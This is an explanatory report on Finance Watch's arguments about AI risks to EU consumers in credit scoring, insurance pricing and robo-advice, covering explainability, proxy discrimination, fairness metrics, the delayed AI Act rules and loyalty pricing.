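# Finance Watch on the risks of AI to consumers in credit, insurance and investment advice

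## Finance Watch and its argument that AI decisions in finance cannot be explained

Finance Watch is a non-profit association in Brussels that campaigns for financial regulation in the public interest. It originated in July 2010, when a cross-party group of 22 members of the European Parliament, who were working on new laws after the financial crisis, complained about the many meeting requests they received from the financial industry and called for an organisation to present opposing arguments. Finance Watch, in *About us*, dates its registration to 28 April 2011 and lists consumer groups, housing associations, trade unions and academics among its members. Its senior research and advocacy officer, Peter Norwood (2026), in the slides *Financial inclusion and consumer rights in an AI world*, reports 17 staff and 110 civil society members, with 20 European countries represented. In its texts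 on AI, Finance Watch argues for stricter law and does not report measurements of its own.

Those texts mainly concern retail finance, meaning the loans, insurance and investments that firms sell to households. Lenders use AI to assess creditworthiness, that is, whether an applicant can and will repay a loan. Insurers use it to estimate risks, set premiums and handle claims, and investment firms use it to give automated advice. According to figures Norwood cites from EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, half of non-life insurers and 24% of life insurers in the EU use AI.

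Thierry Philipponnat, Finance Watch's chief economist and first secretary general, opened the campaign in March 2025 with *Artificial intelligence in finance: how to trust a black box?* A black box is a system whose outputs people can see but whose reasons they cannot follow. According to a summary on a blog about European consumer law, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2025), Philipponnat also worried that supervisors would fall behind the firms they supervise and that banks would come to depend on a few AI suppliers. A second report, *Protecting EU consumers in the age of AI-driven retail finance*, followed on 16 July 2025 and focused more on consumers. Its main demands, as listed in MLex's *Don't delay EU AI rules, address risks unique to retail finance* (2025), were a broader scope for the EU's AI Act, extra rules specific to finance and a common EU liability regime for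 AI. Norwood's slides date from March 2026. In the same year, Finance Watch told a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, that voluntary good practice would not be enough.

Norwood does grant that AI can benefit consumers. Contracts may go through faster, firms may pass on some of their savings, and chatbots answer questions at any hour. More accurate estimates of risk, which are probably a lender's main reason for wanting a complex model, do not appear on his list. Against these benefits he sets five risks:

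- financial exclusion through biased models
- mis-selling, or the sale of products that do not suit the buyer
- unfair price discrimination
- unfair denial of insurance claims
- inability to seek redress

Opacity affects all five. A customer who cannot learn why a firm refused a loan or raised a premium will struggle to show that the firm made a mistake, and Finance Watch fears that regulators will too.

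### The argument from opacity

Finance Watch makes this argument most fully in its response to the Financial Stability Board's consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

1. AI systems derive their conclusions from correlations in the data used to train them. People can also reason by deduction, by abduction (inference to the best explanation), by rules of thumb and by intuition.
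2. Financial regulation, like the methods of finance itself, rests on causation. Someone must be able to connect cause and consequence in each individual case, and a pattern across many cases will not do.
3. AI systems are black boxes. Their outputs are, "by definition", closed to human analysis.
4. People therefore cannot usefully intervene in AI decisions, and accountability, responsibility and transparency, which all presuppose causation, break down.

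There is some tension between this argument and what Finance Watch asks for. If AI outputs were by definition impossible to analyse, no firm could meet a requirement to explain them, and the consistent demand would be a ban. Yet Finance Watch warns of what may happen "without robust explainability requirements", and Norwood wants consumers to have a right to ask for a human review of AI decisions. Both make sense only if people can understand a good deal of what these systems do. The wording has also softened a little. The blog's summary of the March 2025 report calls human oversight and intervention "impossible", while the later response calls intervention "impractical, if not impossible". It seems fairer to test the argument in a moderate form, as a claim about what firms will leave unexplained unless the law obliges them to explain it.

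### Correlation in ordinary credit and insurance

Lenders and insurers relied on correlation long before they used AI. Take a scorecard, the table of points by which a lender ranks applicants. A statistician builds it from the records of past loans, by fitting an equation such as

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ

where p is the probability that the borrower defaults, each x is a fact about the applicant, and each b is the weight that best fits the record of who repaid. If people who had recently moved house defaulted more often, other things equal, then a recent move costs the applicant points. Nobody has to show that moving house causes default, let alone that it will cause this applicant to default. Actuarial tables are simpler still. Of all the people alive at 60, what fraction died before 61? An insurer charges every customer of 60 on the strength of that fraction, which is exactly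 the reasoning "in the aggregate" that Finance Watch attributes to AI.

Causes matter to regulators in some settings. Clayton and Coppola (2025), in *Financial Regulation and AI*, study central banks that might adopt detailed real-time models to protect the financial system as a whole. They formalise a trade-off in which a model may forecast systemic risk accurately while leaving its causes uncertain. Central banks that act on such forecasts have good reason to care about causes, because a correlation can vanish once policy changes. But if a regulator can trade causal knowledge against accuracy, that knowledge is not a precondition of regulation, and the setting is very different from a lender's decision to refuse a loan.

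Much of the difficulty comes from confusing the question of what makes borrowers default with the question of why the lender refused a particular applicant. A scorecard can't show what makes borrowers default, but it gives a complete account of the refusal. The lender can show that a missed payment took 45 points off the applicant's score and that she fell 30 points short of the cut-off. Without the missed payment, she would have had the loan. Accountability in consumer finance mostly requires explaining individual decisions like this one, and a purely correlational formula is enough for that. Finance Watch's case therefore depends mainly on whether people can follow the model.

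The contrast with human reasoning also does little to support the argument. Finance Watch itself lists intuition among human methods, and a loan officer's hunch is about as hard to audit as a neural network. Learning from correlations also doesn't limit a system to induction. Current language models can work through a deduction step by step, although a typical credit-scoring model does not.

### Models that people can read

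A person can read some machine-learning models in full, including logistic regression (the equation above) and short decision trees. The claim that humans cannot analyse AI outputs is false for these models. What a lender gives up by using only such models is an empirical question.

Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared a logistic regression, which is a readable model, with more complex models on 20,000 anonymised applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. Of these cases, 15.2% ended in default within twelve months. The models were compared by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The regression scored 0.734 and a neural network 0.792, so out of 100 such pairs the regression ranks about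 73 correctly and the neural network about 79. The data come from a single lender, and the gap may be smaller or larger in other portfolios, but a bank would pay to close a gap of this size. A rule that allowed only readable models would harm lenders and also some good applicants, whom the less accurate model would misjudge.

A readable model can still be unfair. Alcarva's regression used no sensitive attributes, yet it had a disparate-impact ratio of 0.67, meaning that applicants from the disadvantaged group were approved at about two-thirds the rate of the comparison group. An auditor could have read every weight in the model without finding ethnicity among them. The disparity appears only when someone compares approval rates across groups, and even a complete explanation of a single decision does not include that comparison.

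### Explaining a model from outside

A neural network computes its score through thousands or millions of weights, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading them. Lenders can instead use feature attribution, a family of methods that estimate how much each input moved the score. A common version uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. The analyst picks a reference applicant, such as an average one, switches the inputs one at a time to the real applicant's values, and records how much each switch changes the score. The analyst repeats this for every possible order of switching and averages the changes for each input. These averages add up exactly to the gap between the reference applicant's score and the real applicant's. The lender can then tell the applicant, for example, that her recent house move lowered her score by 20 points and her recent change of job lowered it by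 another 20.

That statement can be correct and still mislead her. Suppose Lender A's model deducts 40 points only from people who have both moved house and changed jobs recently. Lender B's model deducts 40 points from people who have done either, and nothing more from those who have done both. The applicant has done both, and the reference applicant has done neither. The calculation attributes 20 points to the move and 20 to the job for both models. At Lender A she could recover all 40 points by waiting until either event was no longer recent, but at Lender B she would recover nothing until neither was recent. She cannot tell from the attributions which kind of model scored her.

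The explanation also depends on whom she is compared with. If Lender A compares her with someone who has also just moved house but has kept the same job, the move no longer contributes and the change of job accounts for all 40 points. An attribution describes only the model. It gives no reason to think that moving house leads to default, so Finance Watch's complaint about the causes of default still holds, as it does against the old scorecard.

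A lender can partly fix this by running the model again with one input changed, which would immediately distinguish the two cases. Each rerun takes little computation, but reruns cannot fully describe the model, because even 30 yes-or-no inputs allow more than a billion possible applicants, and real models have inputs with many more than two values. More importantly, the applicant has no access to the model and so cannot run these tests.

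Supervisors can get that access. The ACPR (2020), which supervises French banks and insurers, suggested an audit with analytical and empirical parts. Auditors would examine the source code and data, use explanation methods, and test the system as a black box by comparing it with a rival model and running it on benchmark datasets. These tests can expose a fault even if nobody understands the network. Regulators are therefore less helpless than Finance Watch suggests, although the tests do not give an individual customer a reason for a decision.

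Others besides campaigners share this worry. Beau (2025), in an article published by the ACPR, listed explainability, fairness and cybersecurity among the new risks that AI brings to finance. Mitra (2025) reported in *Finance industry urged to embrace "explainable AI"* that the CFA Institute, a global association of investment professionals, had urged firms to put explainability at the centre of their AI systems. This advice assumes that firms can make those systems explainable to a useful degree.

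A narrower claim therefore holds for deep models. A lender can usually tell an applicant which facts weighed most, and can check what would have happened if one of them had been different. But it cannot state the rule it applied, as it could with a scorecard, so the applicant cannot object that the rule is a bad one. This is a real loss of transparency, but it is less clear that it makes the lender less responsible. A lender that chooses a neural network over a scorecard for accuracy is still making a choice, and the law can hold it answerable for the results whether or not it understands them. Holding it answerable becomes a problem where the law requires the customer to prove a fault first.

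### The AI Act and the delay of its high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, already applies special rules to some of these systems. Its strictest duties for permitted systems apply to those it calls high-risk, meaning systems for uses that the Act lists as sensitive. These duties include risk management, good and unbiased data, record-keeping and human oversight. Norwood counts only two listed uses in finance: creditworthiness assessments for personal loans and mortgages, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Finance Watch wants the list to cover all retail financial services.

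These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Parliament voted for the delay on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted it on 29 June, as the consumer federation BEUC reported in *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026). The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, moves the start date for both financial uses to 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned.

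Norwood had objected as soon as the proposal came out. In a Euronews article by Armangau (2025), *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, he called the proposal a strategy to "deregulate to accelerate". He warned that a lender could refuse someone a loan because of a biased model, or an insurer could charge a customer more because of their predicted health, "all without their knowledge or consent".

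The warning covers two separate proposals. The first would change the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and by Norwood's account would let firms train AI models on personal data without asking for consent. It was not part of the AI Omnibus, and in June 2026 BEUC still treated it as the next fight. The second, the delay, does not permit lenders to discriminate, and existing law on data protection and consumer credit continues to apply. But for sixteen months consumers lose a set of checks that firms would have had to make. In BEUC's words, companies "will not have to prove that their systems are safe until December 2027".

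According to Armangau, the Commission justified the delay by saying that member states had been slow to implement the Act and that companies needed time to adapt to complex rules. In the final text, the legislators blamed delays in technical standards, guidance and the appointment of national authorities, and they expected compliance costs to rise significantly if the original date stood. AFME, a financial industry lobby, welcomed the extra time for similar reasons. Hanane Taidi of the TIC Council, which represents companies that assess compliance, told Euronews that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, and that assessment bodies could not start work without them.

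Taidi's point barely applies to lenders. Of the sensitive uses the Act lists, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors, so a firm with a credit-scoring system would assess its own compliance. The lack of standards is a better argument, because a firm that assesses itself needs agreed criteria to do so.

The exemption for older systems may matter more to consumers than the new start date for the high-risk rules. The European Union's legislators confirmed in the AI Omnibus that a type of system lawfully on the market before those rules apply can stay there without additional duties as long as its design does not change significantly. A later start therefore exempts more scoring models. Lenders periodically retrain these models on new data, and the recital explaining the exemption leaves open whether retraining counts as a design change.

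## How AI credit scoring can discriminate and exclude

The first risk on Norwood's list is financial exclusion through biased models. A model can disadvantage an ethnic group even without data on ethnicity, which lenders in the EU mostly do not feed into their models. Following a single loan application is the easiest way to see how.

A loan applicant fills in an online form with her income, job, rent and address. The lender adds her record from a credit bureau, a company that collects data on people's past borrowing, and perhaps, with her permission, the transactions on her current account. A model turns this data into a score, which is higher the more likely she seems to repay. She gets the loan if her score is above a cut-off the lender chose in advance.

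### Records of past loans

The lender trains the model on its own past loans, each marked as repaid or defaulted. Suppose that 9,500 of 10,000 records come from a majority group and 500 from a minority. Training usually minimises the average error, so a change that corrects 20 mistakes about the majority and adds 15 about the minority counts as an improvement. The majority's error rate falls by 0.2 percentage points and the minority's rises by 3. *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), a discussion paper by staff of the French supervisor ACPR, describes this mechanism and adds that errors in the data tend to affect people with unusual incomes or careers. For example, a seasonal worker may look well paid in data collected in July and unemployed in data collected in January.

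Past refusals cause a different problem. A lender finds out whether someone repays only by lending to them, so if its loan officers used to turn away most applicants from one district, the model has few repayment records from there. This can skew the scores in either direction. The model may rate the district too generously if the officers approved only the safest applicants, who repaid unusually well, or too harshly if they charged higher interest there, which led more borrowers to default. If the model goes on refusing the people the officers refused, the lender will never find out whether they would have repaid. It could find out by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

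### Proxies

Ethnicity can still affect a credit score when it is left out of the data. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants from each of two ethnic groups, 700 of the minority and 100 of the majority live in a district with a high default rate. A model that deducts 30 points from everyone in that district penalises 70% of the minority and 10% of the majority, including many people who would have repaid. The postcode is a proxy, meaning permitted data that stands in for a protected trait.

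Deleting the postcode may not help much, because other data can also act as proxies for sensitive variables, and a model with many inputs can combine several weak proxies into a strong one. Chhun and colleagues give type of telephone and spending habits as further examples of proxies, and call the traditional practice of simply excluding sensitive variables "largely obsolete".

Some proxies, such as income, are also good evidence of risk. Unequal schooling and access to jobs lower the incomes of some groups, but a low income also makes a loan harder to repay, so a responsible lender can't ignore it. Under EU law, an apparently neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination, but it can be lawful if it has an objective and proportionate justification. A lender could probably justify using income, but would find it harder to justify using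 the make of an applicant's phone.

### The cut-off and the disparate-impact ratio

The usual measure of the resulting gap is the disparate-impact ratio. If a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in the comparison group and 402 of 1,000 in the disadvantaged group, the ratio is 0.402 / 0.600 = 0.67.

This number depends on the cut-off as well as on the model. Suppose the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, with the second group's curve centred half a standard deviation lower, which roughly reproduces the figures above. The lender now moves the cut-off and leaves the model alone:

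| Cut-off | Approved in first group | Approved in second group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 78% | 0.87 |
| Middle | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Strict | 40% | 23% | 0.56 |

A lender that tightens its standards in a recession can therefore widen the gap between groups without touching the model.

US hiring guidelines treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact, and the financial sector borrowed the rule. By that standard, the lender in the table passes at the lenient cut-off and fails at the other two. In April 2025, an executive order directed US agencies to stop relying on disparate impact, and bank supervisors have since dropped the concept. European firms may still use four-fifths as a rule of thumb, but it doesn't determine whether they have broken EU law.

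A low ratio also does not prove discrimination. Chhun and colleagues define a disparity as any systematic difference between groups, and a bias as a departure from a stated standard such as equal accuracy. They call a bias discrimination only if it is unacceptable given the context, the harm and the law. A ratio of 0.67 is a disparity, but we would need to know more about the applicants to say whether it is also a bias or discrimination.

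### The gap at one lender

Alcarva provides some of that further information in his study of the southern European lender, a preprint of July 2026 that the journal *Risks* has since published. He tested gradient boosting as well as the logistic regression and the neural network. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before. The disadvantaged applicants belonged to what he calls a "marginalized ethno-socioeconomic subgroup". This category combines ethnicity with social position, so the results do not separate the effects of the two.

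| Model | AUC | Disparate-impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |

The network was more accurate than the regression, but it also produced a wider gap in approvals. For every 100 approvals in the comparison group, a disadvantaged group of the same size would have received 67 under the regression and 58 under the network. This supports part of Finance Watch's case, since the model that was harder to interpret also produced more unequal results.

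But the readable regression was already unequal, even among good borrowers. Alcarva measured its equal-opportunity difference, the gap in approval rates among people who repaid, at 16.5 percentage points. If the lender approved 700 of every 1,000 good borrowers in the comparison group, it would have approved about 535 of every 1,000 in the disadvantaged group. A higher default rate among the disadvantaged group's other members may explain why the model gave these good borrowers low scores, but some would still be refused loans they would have repaid. A law requiring lenders to use readable models would have left this gap in place.

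Alcarva then tried to shrink the gap. One method, reweighing, changes how much each past loan counts in training:

weight = (share of records expected if group and repayment were unrelated) / (actual share of records)

Suppose the disadvantaged group accounts for 20% of all records and 85% of all borrowers repaid. If group and repayment were unrelated, repaid loans to the group would make up 17% of the records. If they actually make up 15%, each gets a weight of 17/15, or about 1.13. The group's defaults then make up 5% of the records instead of the expected 3%, so each gets a weight of 0.6. The model trains on the weighted data, in which the group repays as often as everyone else.

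Reweighing raised the ratio to 0.85 but lowered the AUC by 1.1 points, so about one more pair in every 100 came out in the wrong order. Alcarva also tested adversarial debiasing, in which a second model predicts each applicant's group from the first model's output, and training penalises the first model when those predictions are correct. That gave a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765, so at this lender a complex model with a correction was both fairer by this measure and more accurate than the plain regression, a readable model without one. One lender's portfolio is weak evidence for a general rule, but the result suggests that regulators should care more about whether firms test for gaps and correct them than about which type of model they choose.

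Reweighing has two drawbacks. If the group really does default more often, reweighing trains the model on deliberately inaccurate data, and some of the extra approvals will go to people who cannot repay. The lender also has to know who belongs to the group to calculate the weights. The GDPR generally prohibits processing data on ethnicity, with narrow exceptions, so a lender may have legal difficulty measuring the gap it is supposed to close.

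### Finance Watch's remedy: limits on data

Finance Watch mainly wants to control which data goes into the model. The GDPR sets general principles, but Norwood objects that it does not specify which types of data are relevant to which financial product. He wants EU financial laws to list the data that AI systems may collect and use, and to cover the data used to train and test models.

The revised Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 already restricts the data lenders may use. They must base creditworthiness assessments on relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate information, particularly on income, expenditure and financial situation, and may not take any information from social networks. Chhun and colleagues point out that these rules apply to every consumer lending model, whether or not the AI Act classes it as high-risk. But the directive lacks the closed list that Norwood has in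 mind, so lenders have plenty of room to argue about what is "relevant".

Finance Watch had hoped for tighter limits in the Financial Data Access regulation (FiDA), which the European Commission proposed in June 2023. EU law already lets customers share data from their payment accounts with other firms. FiDA would have extended this to savings, investments, pensions and much of insurance. The Commission left out data from creditworthiness assessments, but a lender could still have used data on someone's savings or investments to calculate a credit score. The proposal therefore provided for "data perimeters", guidelines on which data firms should use for which product.

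The dispute was over whether these perimeters would be binding. According to BEUC's February 2025 briefing *Open Finance*, the Commission proposed non-binding guidelines, while Parliament wanted binding standards for credit scores and insurance pricing but only guidelines for mortgages and investments. In a 17 December 2024 position paper, reported by the Luxembourg magazine Delano, Finance Watch criticised the Council for settling for guidelines. It warned that banks as well as technology companies could use the new data to exclude people or push unsuitable loans, but it supported the Council's plan to shut out the largest platforms unless they passed a strict assessment.

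Both Parliament and the Council also wanted to stop firms from denying a service to customers who refused to share data. Such a ban is hard to enforce because, once applicants with healthy savings routinely share their records, a lender can guess that the others have weaker finances and give them lower scores without mentioning the refusal.

FiDA now looks finished, as the Commission announced on 4 November 2026 that it would withdraw the proposal within six months (Domain Brief, *Die EU-Kommission will den Entwurf zum Zugang zu Finanzdaten zurückziehen*). Negotiators had not met since June 2025, and the Commission did not expect a majority in the Council. In IT Finanzmagazin's *EU will bei FIDA den Stecker ziehen* (2026), Jörg Asmussen of the German insurers' association welcomed the end of expensive "data highways" that no customer had asked for, and a representative of the German cooperative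 banks said that FiDA would have opened European financial data to large foreign technology companies. Nolan (2026), in *AI's Back Door to Finance*, instead expects FiDA's end to favour large platforms, arguing that they can negotiate access with banks privately, while small European firms needed the legal right.

The outcome is mixed for Finance Watch. Less of the new data it worried about will flow under a legal right of access, but the data perimeters disappear too, and private agreements between banks and platforms will not include such perimeters. Its demand for binding lists now depends on amendments to other laws.

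The proposed GDPR change on training AI without consent, which Norwood opposes, may affect credit scoring less than it seems. Consent is one of several legal grounds for using personal data under the GDPR, and a lender that trains a model on its own past loans can often rely on another, its "legitimate interests". A conventional scoring model can also score new applicants using only the data available about them, so the limits in the Consumer Credit Directive restrict which data is worth training on. The change matters more for data that people gave to someone other than the lender for another purpose.

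A closed list of permitted data could remove proxies that have little to do with repayment, and it would protect privacy. It would not have closed the gap that Alcarva measured, because his regression already left out sensitive attributes and any sensible list would have to permit income. A list that also barred lenders from holding ethnicity data for testing could make matters worse, since nobody could then calculate the ratio.

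### People with thin credit files

Limits on the data lenders can use can also exclude people. Someone with a thin credit file, such as a young adult or a recent immigrant, has borrowed too little for a credit bureau to report much about them. A lender allowed to consult only the usual records has little reason to approve them, even if they have paid their rent on time for years.

There is decent evidence that unconventional data can fill this gap. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020) studied about 250,000 purchases from a German online furniture shop that delivered goods before customers paid, in effect making short loans. They predicted default from ten facts that customers revealed by visiting the site, such as their device, their email provider and the time of day. These predictions had an AUC of 0.696, against 0.683 for the credit bureau's score, and combining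 the two raised it to 0.736. The predictions worked about as well for customers who had no bureau score. The sums were small and due within weeks, so the result may not carry over to a five-year loan, let alone a mortgage.

Scoring people on data such as the type of device they use also raises the problem of proxies, because that data can reveal a person's background. A shop that used it might approve more people without credit files and still widen the gap between ethnic groups. Some of the extra approvals could also harm the borrowers. The Consumer Credit Directive treats the creditworthiness assessment mainly as protection against unaffordable debt, whereas the AI Act puts more weight on the harm of a wrongful refusal. Using a model that approves more people with thin files may reduce wrongful refusals but leave more people with debt they can't afford.

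Bank transactions look like a better source than browsing data. They directly show income and spending, which the directive tells lenders to examine. Lenders can already obtain them with the customer's permission, whatever happens to FiDA. But a bank statement may also record a donation to a mosque, a trade union subscription or a payment to a clinic. A binding list would have to be quite detailed to help people with thin files without exposing them in this way. It might, for example, let a lender's model use the applicant's monthly income and rent but not the names of everyone she pays.

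## Insurance pricing and automated investment advice

Lenders use models mostly to decide who gets a loan, whereas insurers use them mostly to set how much each customer pays. Suppose two drivers each have expected claims of €400 a year, and the insurer needs €480 from each to cover claims, running costs and an ordinary profit. Charging both €480 is risk-based pricing, because the premium follows the expected claims. If the insurer charges one of them €560 because its software predicts that she is unlikely to switch, the extra €80 comes from price optimisation and is unrelated to how she drives or what she costs to serve.

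Norwood lists "unfair price discrimination" among his five risks but does not distinguish this overcharge from accurate risk-based premiums that can become too high for some people to afford. A ban on price optimisation would help the loyal driver but not someone whose high premium reflects a high risk.

### Paying more for loyalty

An insurer that optimises its prices needs a second model alongside the one that predicts claims. This model estimates how likely a customer is to renew at each possible price, using data such as how long she has stayed. The insurer then looks for the price with the highest expected profit:

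expected profit = (premium − cost) × chance of renewing

If each driver costs the insurer €460 in claims and expenses, it earns €20 on a premium of €480 and €100 on a premium of €560. With invented renewal rates, the calculation looks like this:

| Driver | Renews at €480 | Expected profit | Renews at €560 | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares prices every year | 90% | €18 | 10% | €10 |
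| Rarely compares prices | 95% | €19 | 90% | €90 |

The insurer makes the most money by charging €480 to the driver who shops around and €560 to the one who doesn't. If the insurer does this over several years, it becomes "price walking", where the premium rises a little at each renewal for as long as the customer stays.

The Central Bank of Ireland measured the effect in a 2021 review. Customers who had stayed with an insurer for nine years or more paid on average 14% more for car insurance and 32% more for home insurance than equivalent customers renewing for the first time. Since July 2022, the Central Bank has banned insurers from charging customers more at a second or later renewal than they would charge an equivalent customer at a first renewal. Insurers may still offer discounts to new customers. The percentages describe the market before the ban and do not measure how much customers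 have saved since.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also found price walking in home and motor insurance, as the law firm HFW describes in *FCA focus on retail insurance*. The FCA's rules, in force since January 2022, go further than the Irish ones because insurers may not charge a renewing customer more than an equivalent new customer.

At EU level, EIOPA issued a supervisory statement on differential pricing in non-life insurance in February 2023. EIOPA says price walking can lead to unfair treatment and expects insurers to guard against it when they design and review their products. The statement guides national supervisors in applying existing law but does not ban the practice across the EU, so customers' protection still depends a good deal on where they live.

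Even the national bans probably do not cover all price optimisation, because they rely on comparing customers by how long they have stayed with an insurer. If an insurer predicts from other data that a driver won't switch and charges her €560 from the start, she pays nothing extra for staying longer, so the comparison may not detect the practice.

Fairer Finance, a UK consumer group, found that British insurers use up to 400 data points to price home and car insurance, including the customer's email domain, place of birth and the time of day they apply, according to IFA Magazine's *Insurance industry's data-driven pricing model faces public backlash* (2025). The group said most of these factors have no obvious link to risk and many penalise the poorest households. In its own announcement of the findings, it reported that 54% of consumers thought it unfair to charge people more for car insurance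 because of a low credit score.

A factor with no obvious link to risk may still predict claims. The German furniture shop's data showed that a customer's email provider helped to predict whether they would pay. It might also help to predict car accidents, but it could equally help to predict whether someone will look for a cheaper quote. A supervisor therefore cannot tell from a list of data points whether an insurer is estimating risk or testing how much it can charge. The supervisor would need to see which model uses each factor, or ask the insurer to recalculate premiums without the renewal model.

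Customers are unlikely to detect unfair bias in pricing themselves, since each usually sees only their own price. The UK consumer association Which? told the FCA that highly personalised pricing could make such bias impossible to detect, because prices could no longer be compared between individuals. That is a fair description of the customer's position, but it seems too pessimistic about supervisors, who can request quotes for invented customers that differ in one respect.

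The best defence of price optimisation is that competition returns some of the money to other customers. An insurer that expects to earn €100 a year from each loyal driver can afford to attract new ones with premiums below cost. If a regulator bans the loyalty charge, these introductory offers will probably shrink, and people who switch every year will pay more. The average premium may therefore fall by less than loyal customers save, so their savings should not all be counted as a benefit to consumers as a whole. The argument is weaker as a reason to keep price optimisation, because the practice charges people who do not shop around in order to subsidise people who do.

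### Premiums that some people cannot afford

Accurate risk-based pricing can cause hardship even when no one is overcharged. Suppose an insurer covers 100 households whose expected claims average €400 each, and adds a 20% margin for costs and profit. If it cannot tell the households apart, it charges each one €480. With a better model, it finds that 90 households have expected claims of €200 and ten have expected claims of €2,200. At the same margin, the 90 pay €240 each and the ten pay €2,640 each.

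Every household pays in proportion to its risk, and most save half their premium. The ten may have to go without insurance. A rival that kept charging everyone €480 would soon lose the 90 to the cheaper insurer and make a heavy loss on the remaining ten. So when one insurer adopts a better model, the others are under pressure to follow.

The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, the professional body for UK actuaries, acknowledged much of this in evidence to a House of Lords committee, writing that the theoretical benefits of accurate pricing rest on assumptions that do not always hold. The law bars insurers from discriminating by traits such as race and sex, but a fairly free market gives them strong commercial reasons to use any other factor that predicts claims, including some that the public may think unfair. The concession is notable because actuaries build the pricing models, but it concerns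 insurance in general and applies to older statistical methods as well as to AI.

It is less clear how often finer pricing has excluded people. EIOPA's 2019 review of motor and health insurance, using data from 222 insurers and intermediaries, found no evidence that more detailed risk assessments had so far excluded high-risk customers. EIOPA expected the effect of these methods to grow, and the finding is now seven years old, so it is only mildly reassuring.

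Where exclusion does occur, the remedy has to make some customers pay towards the risks of others. Lawmakers and courts can do this by forbidding insurers to use certain facts, even when those facts predict claims. The EU's Court of Justice ruled out the use of sex in 2011, and the revised Consumer Credit Directive does the same for old cancer diagnoses in insurance linked to consumer loans. A more transparent model would not make it any easier to judge who should share which risks.

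### Finance Watch's proposed ban and the Digital Fairness Act

Norwood wants to ban price optimisation through the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which prohibits misleading and aggressive selling and lists practices that are always unfair. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing that directive with the Digital Fairness Act, a regulation that would apply directly in every member state.

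The proposal adopts only a small part of what Finance Watch wants. As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains in *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 13 would prohibit personalised pricing based on profiling if it is "reasonably likely to cause harm" and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect extra data to find out. An insurer could know that a driver is profitable, because it has calculated a 90% chance that she will renew at €560, without knowing that she is vulnerable. The proposal counts age and credulity among the possible sources of vulnerability, so an insurer that charged very old customers more for staying might be at some risk, but Article 13 would not help an ordinary 45-year-old who dislikes comparison websites.

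Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomed much of the proposal but complained in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that it still leaves too much work to users. The criticism applies well to insurance, since loyal drivers would still have to protect themselves mainly by shopping around each year. But the Commission has kept the existing exception for financial services, which lets member states adopt stricter rules, so Ireland should be able to keep its ban. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions and could still widen Article 13.

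### From a questionnaire to a portfolio

Robo-advice is investment advice or portfolio management delivered by software with little or no human involvement. A typical service asks the customer about her age, income, savings and goals, and about how she would react if her investments fell sharply. It turns the answers into a risk profile and matches the profile to a portfolio, usually a mix of share and bond funds. A textbook formula for the amount to put in shares is:

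proportion in shares = expected extra return / (risk aversion × variance)

Suppose shares are expected to return 4 percentage points a year more than safe assets, with a variance of 0.04. An investor with a risk-aversion score of 2 should put 0.04 / (2 × 0.04), or half her money, in shares. With a score of 4, she should put in a quarter. If she has €20,000 and share prices fall by 40%, she loses €4,000 with a score of 2 and €2,000 with a score of 4. The result depends heavily on the score, which is derived from a few answers on a web form.

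None of this requires machine learning, and a simple robo-adviser may be easier to inspect than a human one. In *Robo-Advising*, the economists Bianchi and Brière ask how large a part AI should play in these services, and suggest "less AI and more XAI" (explainable AI) in their subtitle. The investors' federation BETTER FINANCE also called for clear explanations in its answer to a 2024 Commission consultation, warning that complex services can look simple to their users.

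An automated adviser can mis-sell investments if its questionnaire leaves out basic questions. Someone saving for a house deposit in two years may end up with half the money in shares because the form didn't cover when she would need it. If the form doesn't cover debts, the adviser may also tell a customer to invest money that she should use to pay off a credit card.

Conflicts of interest can also bias a robo-adviser's recommendations. Suppose its owner runs a fund that charges 0.8% a year, while another fund tracking the same index charges 0.2%. With a 5% annual return before fees, €20,000 grows over 20 years to about €45,500 in the owner's fund and about €51,100 in the cheaper one. Human advisers face similar temptations. Software applies the same bias to every customer, which harms more people but also makes the bias easier for a supervisor to find.

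EU investment law already addresses these problems through the suitability test in MiFID II, the main EU directive on investment services. Before recommending an investment or managing a portfolio, a firm must learn about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation and objectives, including her risk tolerance and ability to bear losses. The recommendation must meet her objectives, carry risks she can bear financially, and be something she can understand. If the firm lacks the necessary information, it must not make a recommendation. It must also consider whether an equivalent but cheaper or simpler product would do, and explain in writing to retail clients why its advice suits them.

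Under the detailed rules, a firm also remains fully responsible for the assessment when it uses an automated system. A robo-adviser that never asks when clients need their money might put a house deposit needed in two years into shares. The firm would probably have broken existing law, whether or not anyone could explain the software, but the supervisor would still have to detect the breach.

### Advice from chatbots

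A general chatbot can give investment advice without following a fixed questionnaire, and may ask no questions at all. Its mistakes can sound fluent and confident. In 2025 Which? asked several chatbots how to invest an annual allowance of £25,000 in an ISA, a British tax-free savings account. The limit was £20,000, and ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both failed to point this out.

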